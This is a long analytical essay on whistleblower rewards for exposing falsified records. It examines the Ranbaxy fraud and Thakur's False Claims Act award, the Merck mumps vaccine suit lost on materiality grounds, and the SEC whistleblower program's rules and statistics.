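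Thakur could tell the FDA things that inspectors could not learn from a few days in a factory. His staff had compared internal data with Ranbaxy's filings around the world, so he could direct the FDA to particular drugs and sites. He knew how the company prepared for inspectors. He also knew what Kumar had told the chief executive and the board committee, which is evidence that senior people knew the filings were untrue. But the worst findings in the internal report concerned markets such as Brazil and India, and the FDA needed proof about drugs for Americans. Much of that proof came from the 2006 inspection and from the audit that Ranbaxy carried out after the warning letter.

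Other outsiders had noticed problems. WHO inspectors caught Vimta, a contractor, without an informant because it had copied its data so crudely. Consultants hired by Ranbaxy identified the faults in its stability testing in 2003 and 2005, but they reported to Ranbaxy. In November 2006, the FDA asked for the audits that another consultant, Parexel, had done. Ranbaxy called them confidential, and the Justice Department went to court to obtain them in July 2008.

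Inspectors kept finding problems after the guilty plea. The professional society RAPS described an FDA report of evidence that Ranbaxy staff had overwritten electronic test data until they got acceptable results. The agency prohibited production for the US market at factories in Mohali in September 2013 and Toansa in January 2014, according to the FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*. By then the inspectors had good reason to distrust the company's records, so these discoveries are weak evidence of what a routine inspection would find.

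### Approvals and sales after the tip

Ten days after the conference call with Thakur, the FDA announced that it had approved Ranbaxy's version of the AIDS drug zidovudine for children. An official told him that the agency had approved the drug before he contacted it and could reverse the approval only with proof of fraud. Nine months after his first message, Ranbaxy had received six new approvals.

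The warning letter of June 2006 held up new applications from Paonta Sahib but did not affect drugs already on sale or applications from other factories. On September 16, 2008, the FDA barred imports of more than 30 drugs from Dewas and Paonta Sahib. Eban reports that the FDA had approved 11 of them after Thakur first contacted the agency. The FDA left existing stock in pharmacies because it had no evidence that the drugs were defective, and it exempted an antiviral capsule that nobody else supplied. When a reporter asked why the ban had taken so long, Deborah Autor, the FDA's head of drug compliance, answered that the problems known in 2006 had not been serious enough to justify one.

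On February 25, 2009, the FDA suspended its normal review of applications that contained data from Paonta Sahib. The company then had to show that its data were genuine before the agency would consider them. In January 2012, a consent decree (a court-approved settlement) added independent audits and restrictions on several Indian factories.

The FDA had approved Ranbaxy's generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor only two months earlier. The agency said it assesses each factory separately, and Ranbaxy had moved the planned production to an American site that was not under investigation. Ranbaxy's sales of the drug in the first six months, before costs, were about $600 million, more than the entire later settlement.

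The FDA believed Thakur early on but still took more than three years to stop the imports, partly because it had to prove fraud drug by drug and factory by factory. A reward does not shorten that work unless the informant can also supply the proof.

### What Ranbaxy admitted

Much of what is commonly said about Ranbaxy goes beyond its guilty plea. The table separates the main claims.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Ranbaxy's position |
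|---|---|---|
| Ranbaxy USA sold adulterated batches of Sotret, gabapentin and ciprofloxacin, produced in 2005 and 2006 | Guilty plea | Admitted |
| It was late in reporting failed tests of Sotret and gabapentin to the FDA | Guilty plea | Admitted |
| It gave false stability test dates for four antibiotics in annual reports filed in 2006 and 2007 | Guilty plea | Admitted |
| Many applications with data from Paonta Sahib contained untrue statements | FDA letter of 2009, based largely on Ranbaxy's audit | Supplied corrections; admitted some of the practices |
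| Public programs paid for drugs that fell materially short in strength, purity or quality | Civil settlement | Denied, except where the plea covers the same conduct |
| Senior managers approved AIDS drug applications with missing or falsified data | Thakur's suit | Denied |
| Scientists tested brand-name drugs in place of Ranbaxy's own | Employees' accounts in Eban | Not part of the plea |

A drug is "adulterated" in the legal sense if its manufacture or testing fell short of good manufacturing practice, even if the tablets are sound. But some of the admitted conduct involved drugs that had failed a test. Ranbaxy USA knew in January 2003 that a batch of Sotret had failed a stability test, and it kept distributing the batch for another 13 months. In the summer of 2007 it learned that batches of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, contained unknown impurities and would not last until their expiry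 date, but it did not tell the FDA until October.

Ranbaxy denied the allegations in the State of Connecticut's *State Settlement Agreement*, one of the agreements that divided the civil settlement money among the states. Companies often deny liability when they settle, so the denial is weak evidence that the allegations were untrue. But no court tested the allegations, and prosecutors did not charge any Ranbaxy executive.

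### The award

Of the $500 million, $130 million was a criminal fine and $20 million was a criminal forfeiture. This $150 million was outside the award base. The other $350 million settled the civil claims, and $118.2 million of it went to the states. That left a federal share of about $231.8 million, from which Thakur received about $48.6 million:

$48.6 million ÷ $231.8 million = 21 percent

His 21 percent share is within the legal range for suits that the government takes over. The federal award was about 14 percent of the whole civil settlement and less than 10 percent of the announced $500 million total. If he had received 21 percent of that total, his award would have been about $105 million. State awards were separate. Connecticut, for example, agreed to pay him $4,845.89 of the roughly $752,000 it received. Discounted at 5 percent a year, the federal award was worth about $33 million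 on the day of his first message to regulators, nearly eight years earlier.

The criminal fine covered Ranbaxy USA's admitted lies about test dates. Thakur's award came from civil claims, which Ranbaxy mostly denied, about drugs of the wrong strength, purity, quality or formulation. In Law360's *Takeaways From Largest Drug Safety Settlement* (2013), lawyers who defend such companies argue that the False Claims Act does not generally cover manufacturing violations that don't affect the drug itself. If they are right, a company that falsified the test dates of sound drugs could pay a large fine while its informant got no award.

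### Whether the reward caused the disclosure

Thakur filed his qui tam suit on April 13, 2007, about 20 months after his first message. By then the FDA had inspected both factories and sent its warning letter, and armed investigators had searched Ranbaxy's US headquarters in Princeton, New Jersey, on February 14. FDA officials said in 2008 that the investigation began with information they received in August 2005, so the suit cannot have started it.

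An informant might still approach a regulator first and hope for a reward later. Thakur told Eban that until he found a lawyer, "I had no idea what a whistleblower was." He had just been awarded $48.6 million, which gave him a reason to say this, but his conduct supports the claim. He began under a false name and went without a lawyer until 2007, though a colleague could have sued first during that time and taken the award. In Eban's account, he acted because he could not stop thinking about the patients, particularly those in Africa who depended on Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs. He had also already lost his job, so he risked less by reporting than a current employee would have. He still feared for his family's safety and paid for a guard outside his home day and night.

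The reward could have mattered more after March 2007, when he heard of an organization that finds lawyers for whistleblowers. By then he was worried about his own legal position, and a lawyer who expects a share of the award may take a client who can't pay in advance. Eban writes that he became more deeply involved once he had a lawyer. His suit also gave the government a civil claim to settle along with the criminal charges, although the Justice Department might have brought such a claim without him.

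There is little sign that the reward led others who knew of the falsification to come forward, though Thakur described it as common knowledge among senior managers. Kathy Spreen, an executive in the US office, became suspicious in 2004 when Ranbaxy's data for two drugs matched the brand-name products too perfectly. She spent more than a year trying to change her superiors' minds, left in June 2005, and later spoke to congressional investigators under subpoena. In 2009 a company lawyer discovered that colleagues had secretly bought a competitor's version of isotretinoin and carried it to India while Ranbaxy was supposed to be retesting its own. The executives he told ordered him to drop the matter, and he wrote a memo for the files. The False Claims Act offered a share of recoveries throughout this period, but it couldn't motivate employees who had never heard of it. Even if the lawyer had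 known about the reward, Thakur's earlier suit, which was still under seal, might well have barred him from claiming it.

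## Merck's mumps vaccine and the question of materiality

Dinesh Thakur received $48.6 million for his information about Ranbaxy. Stephen Krahling and Joan Wlochowski, who had worked in a Merck laboratory, alleged in a qui tam suit that the company's data about its mumps vaccine were false. They spent fourteen years on the suit and received nothing. The courts assumed, without deciding, that the data were false, and ruled that the falsehood made no difference to the agency that bought the vaccine.

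From 1967 to 2022, Merck was the only company with a US license for a mumps vaccine. It sold the vaccine mainly in MMR-II, a combination vaccine that also protects against measles and rubella. The FDA examined Merck's data and licensed the product, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) bought it for children whose families could not afford it. Relators who alleged that the data were false therefore had to show that the data mattered to the CDC's decision to pay.

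### The allegations about potency and laboratory tests

The amount of live virus in the vaccine declines in storage. Shwartz (2024), writing for the Third Circuit in *United States of America ex rel. Krahling v. Merck & Co, Inc*, explained that Merck promised on its label a potency of 4.3 on a logarithmic scale, or about 20,000 infectious units per dose, and a shelf life of 24 months. Merck took the figure to mean the potency at release. The FDA decided that doses had to meet it at the end of the shelf life, so from February 2000 Merck put more virus in each dose, with a minimum of 5.0, or 100,000 units.

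After the FDA warned Merck in 2001 about older lots still on the market, the company worked out that 225 lots, about 23 million doses, might be below 4.3 at expiry. It expected 107 of these to be below 4.0, half the labelled amount. Merck mentioned the 107 lots in drafts of its reply to the FDA but not in the version it sent, where it told the agency only that a dose starting at 4.3 would average 3.6 after 24 months. The FDA closed the matter in April 2001 without requiring Merck to withdraw any lots.

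Internal documents also suggested that Merck could not be sure even the fuller doses would stay at or above 4.3 for more than about 12 months. The concern is plausible because a dose that starts at the new minimum of 5.0 and loses 0.7 over two years ends at exactly 4.3. Merck answered that the documents relied on preliminary data and that no lot made after the increase had tested below 4.3 within its 24 months.

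The other allegations concerned a clinical trial called Protocol 007. Merck wanted permission to lower the amount of virus it promised on the label, and had to show that a weaker dose would still produce antibodies in nearly all children. One of the trial's tests checked whether antibodies in a child's blood could neutralize the virus. A child counted as a success only if the blood tested negative before vaccination and positive afterwards.

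When Merck ran the test with the strain of virus used to make the vaccine, the success rate was 91 to 96 percent. The FDA required strains closer to those that circulate outside the laboratory, and with these the rate ranged from 76 percent down to 56 percent or lower. Merck then proposed another strain, which the FDA accepted as close enough to a natural one. It also changed the test by adding rabbit antibodies to the samples.

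Krahling and Wlochowski worked in the laboratory that ran the changed test. In 2001 one of them told the FDA that staff were destroying data and had a policy of fraudulently lowering the share of samples that tested positive before vaccination. Only children who tested negative before vaccination could count as successes, so each sample changed from positive to negative would add a child to that group.

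The tip in 2001 led the FDA to inspect the laboratory, and the inspection confirmed some irregularities. The FDA observed that staff had changed raw data without justification and that notebooks did not identify the technician for each task. Merck replied that it had retrained its staff and that a reanalysis with corrected data did not change the result. The FDA rejected the reanalysis because Merck had not fixed the method in advance, though it agreed to consider the original results. In 2004 it refused the label change. Three years later it allowed Merck to rely only on another antibody test, known as ELISA, instead of the one the informant had complained about, and approved a labelled potency of 4.1.

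The two former employees filed their suit in April 2010, alleging that Merck had misled the CDC by concealing and misrepresenting facts about the vaccine. Two years later, the government declined to intervene. Eric Alexander, writing on a blog by lawyers who defend drug companies, notes that the potency allegations eventually relied on Merck documents obtained during a decade of litigation, which went well beyond what the former employees knew in 2001. He considers the suit a waste of resources. But his point also supports private suits, because this one uncovered company records that the FDA had not seen.

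In July 2023 Judge Chad Kenney granted Merck summary judgment, a ruling without trial for cases in which no reasonable jury could find for the other side. He could decide the case on materiality alone, so he assumed that Merck had made false claims without ruling on whether it had.

### What makes a falsehood material

Under the False Claims Act, a falsehood is material if it has "a natural tendency to influence" the payment of money or could influence it. The Supreme Court explained how to apply this test in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a case about a Massachusetts clinic that billed Medicaid for mental health treatment by unqualified staff. The Court called the requirement demanding. A judge must consider how the recipient of the false statement acted, or probably would have acted, on learning the truth.

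*Escobar* offers three main considerations. The first is whether the government made compliance with the broken rule a condition of payment, which is relevant but not decisive. A violation is not material merely because the government could have refused to pay. The second is whether the violation was minor or insubstantial. The third is what the government does when it knows about a violation. If it pays a claim in full despite actual knowledge that the company broke a requirement, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. If it consistently refuses to pay in such cases, and the company knows this, that is evidence that the requirement was material.

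A false regulatory record can therefore matter to an inspector, who checks whether it is true, but be immaterial under the Act if a court finds that the truth would not have changed a purchase.

### The Third Circuit's reasoning

On August 6, 2024, the Third Circuit affirmed Kenney's ruling in an opinion by Shwartz that does not bind later panels. The relators had named five conditions for the CDC's purchases: an FDA license, a recommendation from the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, sufficient shelf life, fitness for purpose and compliance with good manufacturing practice.

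Shwartz found that Merck had the license, and the relators had expressly given up any argument that it obtained the license by deceiving the FDA. The advisory committee had recommended the vaccine. The MMR-II contracts required 12 months of remaining shelf life, not the 24 months stated on the label, and the relators had no evidence that any dose fell short of 12 months or that the vaccine was unfit for its purpose. The remaining issue was manufacturing practice. Shwartz reasoned that even if Merck had violated the rules by misstating potency and effectiveness, the CDC already knew from its own studies that the vaccine worked less well in practice than in clinical trials, and had kept buying it.

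The court treated the alleged falsehoods as minor because, in its view, Merck's laboratory results did not determine the CDC's decision to buy the vaccine. The CDC bought it on the advice of the advisory committee, which relied on the same field studies of how often vaccinated people still caught mumps. In 2017 the committee put the median effectiveness of two doses at 88 percent, with estimates from 31 to 95 percent.

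The court wrote most about what the government knew and did. One of the relators had gone to the FDA in 2001, and the government began investigating the suit in 2010. In 2019, the relators had parts of their expert's report and testimony, along with Merck's responses, sent to the heads of the CDC, the FDA and the health department. The CDC nevertheless negotiated about eighteen annual contracts with Merck between 2001 and 2019, paid each in full and did not try to lower the price. After the FDA approved a competing vaccine from GSK in 2022, the CDC kept buying from Merck and described the two products as "fully interchangeable".

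The Justice Department, though it had not joined the case, disputed that the government had actual knowledge. It told Kenney that officials had a lot of information but had not yet "distilled and synthesized" it well enough to say whether Merck's claims were false. Shwartz answered that the government knew the facts, even though it had not worked through them in three and a half years.

She also treated the regulator's knowledge as relevant, along with the buyer's. This rule is hard on relators when agencies divide the work as they did here. A CDC witness testified that the CDC defers to the FDA on manufacturing compliance, and the FDA stays out of the CDC's purchasing to protect its scientific independence. The CDC could therefore keep buying because the FDA had not acted, even though the FDA never had to consider whether the CDC was getting what it paid for.

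### How much continued purchase proves

The relators argued that the CDC had been a customer "by force, not by choice". No other American mumps vaccine existed until two years before the ruling. An agency with no other supplier would keep buying a vaccine with dubious paperwork, and quite possibly one that was weaker than promised, because the alternative was to leave children unprotected. The CDC's purchases show that the vaccine was better than nothing, but not that officials thought the data were sound or would have accepted the same data from one of several suppliers.

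The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *U.S. ex rel. Krahling & Wlochowski v. Merck & Co. Inc* (2023), a brief supporting the relators, argued that materiality requires a holistic approach in which no single factor is decisive. Shwartz agreed that the *Escobar* considerations are not a three-part test, but she rejected the relators' complaint that Kenney had used the CDC's continued purchases under all three headings. She reasoned that he was free to do so because materiality is one overall question.

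The court's best answer to the sole-supplier argument is that the CDC could have used its leverage to ask for a lower price, a shorter labelled shelf life or new tests, but asked for none of them. The purchases after 2022 are weaker evidence than they seem. According to *In re Merck Mumps Vaccine Antitrust Litigation* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2024), GSK had to show that its vaccine was not inferior to Merck's, and it used the same or similar laboratory tests as Protocol 007. The comparison could show that the products were alike without showing that the tests behind both were reliable.

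The CDC's field studies are more convincing because they measured protection independently of Merck. They gave the agency good reason to keep buying the vaccine. But effectiveness is normally lower in the field than in a trial, so the CDC could not have inferred from a gap between the two that anyone had altered laboratory counts. The studies could reassure the agency about the vaccine's average effectiveness without resolving the allegations about Merck's records.

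Montgomery-Reeves's opinion came in a separate case, in which doctors and medical practices alleged that Merck had overcharged them by keeping GSK out of the market with inflated claims on the vaccine's label. The Third Circuit had to take the facts in the doctors' favour, and on that basis found "troubling evidence" that Merck had misrepresented the vaccine to protect its apparent monopoly. It still ruled for Merck in October 2024, because a company is generally immune from antitrust liability for the result of a government decision it petitioned for, in this case the FDA's approval of the label.

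Shwartz, who had written the qui tam opinion two months earlier, dissented. She thought a jury should decide whether Merck had lost its immunity because of misrepresentations, but noted that no party called the vaccine unsafe or ineffective. On October 20, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the doctors' appeal (Perlman, 2025, *Justices Won't Review Merck's Immunity From Vaccine Claims*). That refusal concerned antitrust immunity and did not address Krahling and Wlochowski's suit or materiality.

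### Deceiving the regulator to get paid by someone else

Krahling and Wlochowski could have argued that the vaccine kept its license only because Merck deceived the FDA, and that every sale to the CDC was therefore tainted. Alexander suggests they avoided this argument because it might have led the court to leave the matter to the FDA. Other relators have made the same argument, and appeals courts have disagreed about how to interpret the FDA's silence.

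In *D'Agostino v. ev3* (2016), a former sales representative alleged that ev3 had misled the FDA to win approval of Onyx, a device for treating abnormal blood vessels in the brain. The First Circuit affirmed the dismissal of that claim. He had to show that the deception caused the approval, but in the six years after he raised the alleged fraud, the FDA had neither recalled the device nor required a new label. The judges also worried that allowing the claim would let a jury cancel the value of an approval that the FDA was content to leave in place.

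The Ninth Circuit took a different view in *Campie v. Gilead* (2017). Two former employees alleged that Gilead had used an ingredient from an unapproved Chinese factory in its HIV drugs, then concealed or falsified test results to get the factory approved. Gilead pointed out that the FDA had never withdrawn approval of the drugs. The court replied that the FDA may leave a drug on the market for reasons unrelated to whether it was deceived, and that a company should not be able to use an approval obtained by fraud to defeat a claim of fraud. The parties also disputed what the government knew and when, and Gilead had since stopped using the factory.

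The cases differ partly in their facts and timing. *Campie* decided only that a complaint could go forward, whereas Krahling and Wlochowski lost after years of discovery. But the courts also disagree about how much a regulator's inaction proves, and Ranbaxy's history supports the Ninth Circuit. The FDA took Thakur's information seriously, yet it approved several more Ranbaxy drugs in the following months and waited three years to ban imports. A judge looking at those approvals in 2006 could easily have concluded that the agency did not care. The eighteen years of inaction in Merck's case are stronger evidence, though the lack of another supplier could explain most of that inaction.

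*Campie* did not lead to an award either. In 2018 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that it would seek dismissal if the case went back to the trial court, and in 2019 the trial judge granted its request.

### Jackson's suit and the rulings since 2024

Brook Jackson's suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial involved a more direct link between the FDA's decision and the government's payment. Judge Michael Truncale's 2024 order in the case describes a contract under which the government would pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorized or approved the vaccine, so fraud that secured the authorization would also have secured the payment.

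Truncale had dismissed an earlier version of Jackson's fraud claims in 2023. Ventavia, her former employer, argued at the time that the government had known of her allegations for years and had authorized Pfizer's vaccines anyway, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pfizer Defeats Whistleblower Suit Over Covid-19 Clinical Trial* (2023). Jackson then amended her complaint to allege that the defendants had obtained the contract money by deceiving the FDA.

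The Justice Department accepted that fraud in inducing an FDA approval "may be the basis" for a valid claim, but objected that the FDA had known of Jackson's allegations before it acted. She had called the agency's hotline on September 25, 2020, and FDA staff spoke with her for several hours soon afterwards. The FDA authorized the vaccine on December 11. The department's position resembles the reasoning in *D'Agostino* that a regulator is unlikely to have been deceived if it heard the accusation and approved the product anyway.

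The Fifth Circuit did not have to rule on that argument, because Willett upheld the dismissal on the ground that the government had the right to end the suit. The German-language news site Pressecop24, in *New Orleans* (2026), reports that the judges did not address the other grounds for dismissal and that the ruling bars Jackson, but not the government, from bringing the claims again. The case therefore adds little to the law of materiality. Mondaq says 2025 brought no landmark appellate decision on the Act, and the only Supreme Court ruling on it that year was narrow.

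Courts have made it easy for the government to stop a suit. Arnold & Porter's *The Dust Settles* (2025) describes another Fifth Circuit decision, from April 2025, that upheld a dismissal over the relator's objection. Truncale cited a 1998 case in which an appeals court let the government end a suit that had merit because the government thought further litigation would harm the citrus industry. A relator whose allegation is true and material can therefore still receive nothing.

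### Reports that lead to no sanction

In the employee's calculation, the materiality requirement can reduce p, the chance of a sanction that pays an award, to nearly zero even if the employee can prove the falsehood perfectly. If no sanction follows, the government has the information, but the employee receives nothing because the award is a percentage of what the company pays.

Materiality is harder to prove when a product has no substitute. Suppose two employees have equally good proof that their companies invented test results. One company makes a generic drug that five competitors also sell, and the other makes the only vaccine against a disease. A public buyer can easily drop the generic manufacturer, and its refusal to pay would be evidence of materiality, but it can't drop the vaccine. The second employee is therefore less likely to earn a reward, even though their information may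 matter more to public health.

Early reporting can also hurt a later suit. Shwartz counted the 2001 tip, the 2010 complaint and the expert material from 2019 as sources of the government's knowledge, so when the CDC kept paying, each of the relators' warnings to officials added to the evidence against them. This argument is weaker for payments made before the government learns of a falsehood. Shwartz distinguished an earlier Third Circuit case, *Druding v. Care Alternatives* (2023), partly because the parties there disputed when the government had found out. An employee who cares only about the award therefore has a reason to document past payments and sue, and less reason to ask a regulator to examine the records first.

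Protection against retaliation under the False Claims Act depends on a similar link to government money. Sheppard's *Fifth Circuit* (2026) explains that Jackson's retaliation claim failed because she had not alleged that she connected the breaches she reported with fraud against the government. The judges called the timing of her dismissal "suspicious", but held that this could not make up for the missing connection. An employee who tells a regulator that a record is false, without mentioning public money, therefore risks being fired and then losing a retaliation claim under the Act, though other state and federal laws may protect such reports.

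## The SEC whistleblower program

Krahling and Wlochowski lost their suit because they could not show that the truth about Merck's data would have changed a government purchase. An informant to the SEC doesn't have to show any such effect. The agency's program under the Dodd-Frank Act covers violations of securities law, including false accounts that a public company files. But, as in any tip-and-award program, the agency alone decides whether to bring a case.

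### From a tip to a payment

An informant must give the SEC original information voluntarily and in writing. "Voluntarily" means before the SEC or certain other authorities have asked about the subject, so an accountant who first mentions false invoices when investigators ask about them is too late. Original information can come from the informant's own knowledge or analysis. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), the analysis may start from public documents if it reveals something not generally known.

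The program is therefore more open to outsiders than the False Claims Act, which has a public-disclosure bar. Someone who noticed that a suspicious number of results fell just inside a limit, as in the Gujarat pollution reports, could in principle earn an award for the analysis. About 38 percent of the people who received SEC awards in fiscal 2024 (about 18 of 47) were outsiders, such as investors or competitors, but only ten of the year's awards involved independent analysis. Some outsiders evidently learned facts firsthand, perhaps through business dealings with the company.

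The SEC's Office of Market Intelligence sorts the tips. In April 2024 it had 22 attorneys, three accountants, three market surveillance specialists and a few other staff, according to a letter from the SEC (2024) to Senator Charles Grassley. In fiscal 2023 the office processed more than 40,000 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds, or about 1,800 for each attorney. A message as vague as Thakur's first one to the FDA would probably fail at the SEC too.

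If an investigation ends in sanctions above $1 million, the case becomes a covered action. The SEC posts a notice on its website, and informants have 90 days to apply for an award. Attorneys in its Office of the Whistleblower ask the investigators what each applicant contributed and recommend a decision. A panel of enforcement staff then issues a preliminary decision, which the applicant can contest before the Commission issues a final order. If the Commission denies an award, the applicant can appeal to a federal court. Informants whose tips led to no case receive no award decision, so they have nothing to appeal.

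Awards in a case total 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. They come from the Investor Protection Fund, which the SEC finances entirely from sanctions that violators pay, not from money it returns to harmed investors. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes an informant who explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped investigators prepare subpoenas. The Commission granted an award but paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money.

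The award base can also include money that another agency collects in a related action, such as a criminal case. This is an advantage over the False Claims Act, which gave Thakur no share of Ranbaxy's criminal fine. But the SEC must first bring a successful covered action of its own.

### How the SEC sets the percentage

The SEC presumes that an informant should receive the maximum award of 30 percent if that award is unlikely to exceed $5 million, which corresponds to collections of about $16.7 million, and if the informant did nothing that counts against an award. The SEC can still pay less if the informant gave only limited help or if a maximum award would be against the public interest. In fiscal 2024 it applied the presumption in about 90 percent of the cases small enough to qualify.

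In larger cases, the SEC pays more for significant information, continuing help to investigators, and tips about violations that are still harming investors or that took place partly abroad. Informants don't have to use their company's internal reporting system, but they may receive more if they do. In one fiscal 2024 case, an employee's persistent internal reports led the employer to investigate and report itself to the SEC, and the employee received more than $37 million.

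The SEC pays less to informants who took part in or profited from the misconduct, unreasonably delayed reporting it, or interfered with internal reporting. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement in the misconduct. An employee who signed a false record may therefore still receive an award, though a smaller one. An employee who waits to gather better evidence also risks a smaller award, but without that evidence the tip may not persuade the office that sorts the tips.

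The program also pays for corroboration, which the False Claims Act's first-to-file bar discourages. In August 2024 two whistleblowers shared about $98 million for an SEC action and a related case. The first, whose tip had started the investigations, received about $82 million. The second, who came later but contributed significantly to one aspect of the cases, received about $16 million.

### Monsanto's rebates

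In February 2016 Monsanto agreed to pay the SEC $80 million over its accounting for rebates on its weedkiller Roundup, which had been losing sales to cheaper generics. In 2009 Monsanto's sales staff told retailers that if they bought heavily in the last quarter of the company's fiscal year, they could join a rebate program in 2010. Accounting rules required Monsanto to record part of the cost in 2009, along with the sales the promise had helped produce, but it recorded the cost in 2010. Late in fiscal 2009 it also promised its two largest distributors $44.5 million in rebates and again recorded the cost a year late.

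The delay made Monsanto's profits for 2009 look higher than they were. Monsanto settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Monsanto's sales and rebates were genuine, and an SEC reviewer could have found both in the accounts. But Monsanto recorded the rebates in the wrong year, much as Ranbaxy's stability tests had the wrong dates. To discover the error, a reviewer needed to know when the company had promised the rebates. Sales and finance staff could have known this, but the published accounts would not have shown it.

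In August 2016 the SEC announced an award of more than $22 million to a company insider whom it did not name, and credited a detailed tip and extensive help in exposing a well-hidden fraud. Press reports linked the award to Monsanto and described the recipient as a former financial executive there. If they were right, the informant received about 28 percent of the penalty:

$22 million ÷ $80 million = 27.5 percent

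Thakur's federal award was less than 10 percent of what Ranbaxy paid. The Monsanto informant received a larger share because the whole penalty counted towards the award, with no criminal fine or state share to subtract. The SEC could also punish the false entry itself, because securities law requires public companies to keep accurate books.

### Retaliation and agreements to keep silent

An informant who wants to remain anonymous can file through a lawyer, and doesn't have to reveal their identity to the SEC until it is about to pay them an award. The lawyer can answer investigators' questions without naming the client. Thakur had no such intermediary when he wrote to regulators under a false name.

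Employees who give their names need protection against retaliation, which Dodd-Frank provides only to those who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, a data center company, said the company dismissed him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not reported them to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that he could not sue under Dodd-Frank's retaliation provision, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC.

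The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report internally, but they must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days and can't claim the double back pay that Dodd-Frank allows. An accountant who finds a false entry and tells only her manager, probably the most natural thing to do, therefore has weaker protection than one who also writes to the SEC. This conflicts with the award rules, under which internal reporting is a reason to pay more.

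SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action to impede someone from communicating with the SEC about a possible violation, including using a confidentiality agreement to do so. The rule matters for false records because an employee who leaves after a dispute over them may promise silence in a severance agreement. By the end of September 2024, the SEC had brought 32 enforcement actions over attempts to impede reporting, 11 of them in fiscal 2024. In the largest case to concern only this rule, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million. The SEC charged that the firm's settlement agreements had impeded hundreds of its clients from reporting possible violations.

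Over the same period, the SEC had brought only five actions over retaliation. An employee who loses a job after reporting will therefore usually have to sue without the agency's help, and the cost of suing is part of C in the employee's calculation.

### Tips and awards by year

The SEC received about 3,000 tips in fiscal 2012, the program's first full year, and nearly 7,000 in fiscal 2020. The number then rose quickly, but much of the later increase came from two people. Law360's *A Look At SEC CFTCs Record Year For Whistleblower Awards* (2024) reports that they sent about 7,000 tips in fiscal 2023 and 14,000 in fiscal 2024. The SEC attributes about 12,000 more in fiscal 2025 to the same two people. The table subtracts these tips where a figure is available. The totals for 2026 come from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

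| Fiscal year | Tips | Without the two heaviest filers | Awards | People granted awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,210 | no figure | about $564 million | 108 |
| 2022 | 12,322 | no figure | about $229 million | 103 |
| 2023 | 18,354 | about 11,400 | nearly $600 million | 68 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | about 11,000 | over $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 15,000 | over $60 million | 48 |
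| 2026 | about 26,000 | no figure | over $158 million | 65 |

Tips from everyone else fell slightly from 2023 to 2024, although the official total rose by more than a third. They then rose by about 4,000, or 36 percent, in 2025, after Carlton Fields, a law firm, had reasonably concluded that the program seemed to be leveling off. Artificial intelligence may explain part of the growth. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that, according to whistleblower lawyers, AI is producing a surge of tips, some of which may eventually lead to compelling cases. AI could help an employee explain a real fraud clearly or help somebody with no evidence write a plausible accusation, and the totals do not separate the two.

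Few tips concern the kind of record that Monsanto falsified. In fiscal 2025 only 11 percent, or about 3,000 of 27,000, were about corporate disclosures and financial statements, compared with 28 percent about market manipulation and 27 percent about offering fraud (fraud in the sale of investments). Informants choose these categories themselves. If none of the 3,000 disclosure tips came from the two heaviest filers, they made up about 20 percent of everyone else's tips, so the category could be nearly twice as important as the official percentage suggests, though still a minority.

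Award totals vary much more than the number of people paid, because a few large awards make up much of the money. The largest award in the program's history, $279 million, was almost half of the fiscal 2023 total. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*), but the total for the year was still more than twice the previous year's. About a third of it came from one award of more than $50 million in April, for a tip about misleading disclosures to investors (Legal 500, *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding*, 2026).

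The SEC refused awards to 275 people in fiscal 2025, and about 15 percent of the people who received a final decision got an award. In fiscal 2021 to 2023, the Commission's final orders contained 285 awards and 498 denials, so 36 percent were awards. The lower rate in 2025 suggests a harder year for applicants. But the 2025 rate is a poor estimate of a well-informed employee's chances, because anybody can apply once the SEC posts a notice, and the agency refuses people whose information its investigators never received or never used. It also barred five people from the program in 2025 for repeatedly filing frivolous claims.

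A rough average per tip is more useful to someone deciding whether to report. Awards in fiscal 2024 to 2026 came to about $473 million. If they mostly rewarded tips from three years earlier, they correspond to about 35,900 tips, excluding 7,000 from the two heaviest filers in 2023. The average is then about $13,000 per tip, compared with about $727,000 for each qui tam suit over health programs. An award of $13,000 would persuade few people to risk a career. But sending a tip costs far less than filing a lawsuit, and many tips probably contain little evidence, so an employee with documents could expect much more than the average.

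### Whistleblowers' share of enforcement

The SEC's counts can also be used to estimate how much of its enforcement depends on paid informants. The calculation has to span several years because an informant may report a fraud in one year, the SEC may bring an action some years later, and the award may come later still. The Investor Protection Fund's accounts show part of this delay. In fiscal 2025, the SEC granted little more than $60 million in awards, but the fund paid informants about $170 million because it was also paying awards from earlier years.

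Covered actions are the best starting point because only they can lead to an award. The SEC posted notices of 148 covered actions in fiscal 2021, 149 in 2022 and 201 in 2023, an average of 166 a year. It granted awards in 28 covered actions in fiscal 2024 and 31 in fiscal 2025. If most of these awards were for actions posted in the three earlier years, informants earned awards in 17 to 19 percent of the actions large enough to qualify.

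The share is lower when the comparison includes small cases. The SEC filed 462 stand-alone actions in fiscal 2022 and 501 in fiscal 2023, not counting proceedings that follow automatically from another case or actions over late filings. The 28 to 31 actions with awards are about 6 percent of that annual number.

Of the 47 people who received awards in fiscal 2024, 27 had caused the SEC to open an investigation or examination and 20 had contributed significantly to one already open. If the same proportions hold for cases, about one in ten large actions began with an informant whom the SEC later paid. This estimate leaves out informants who helped but never applied for an award or did not qualify, but the SEC might have found some of these violations without a tip.

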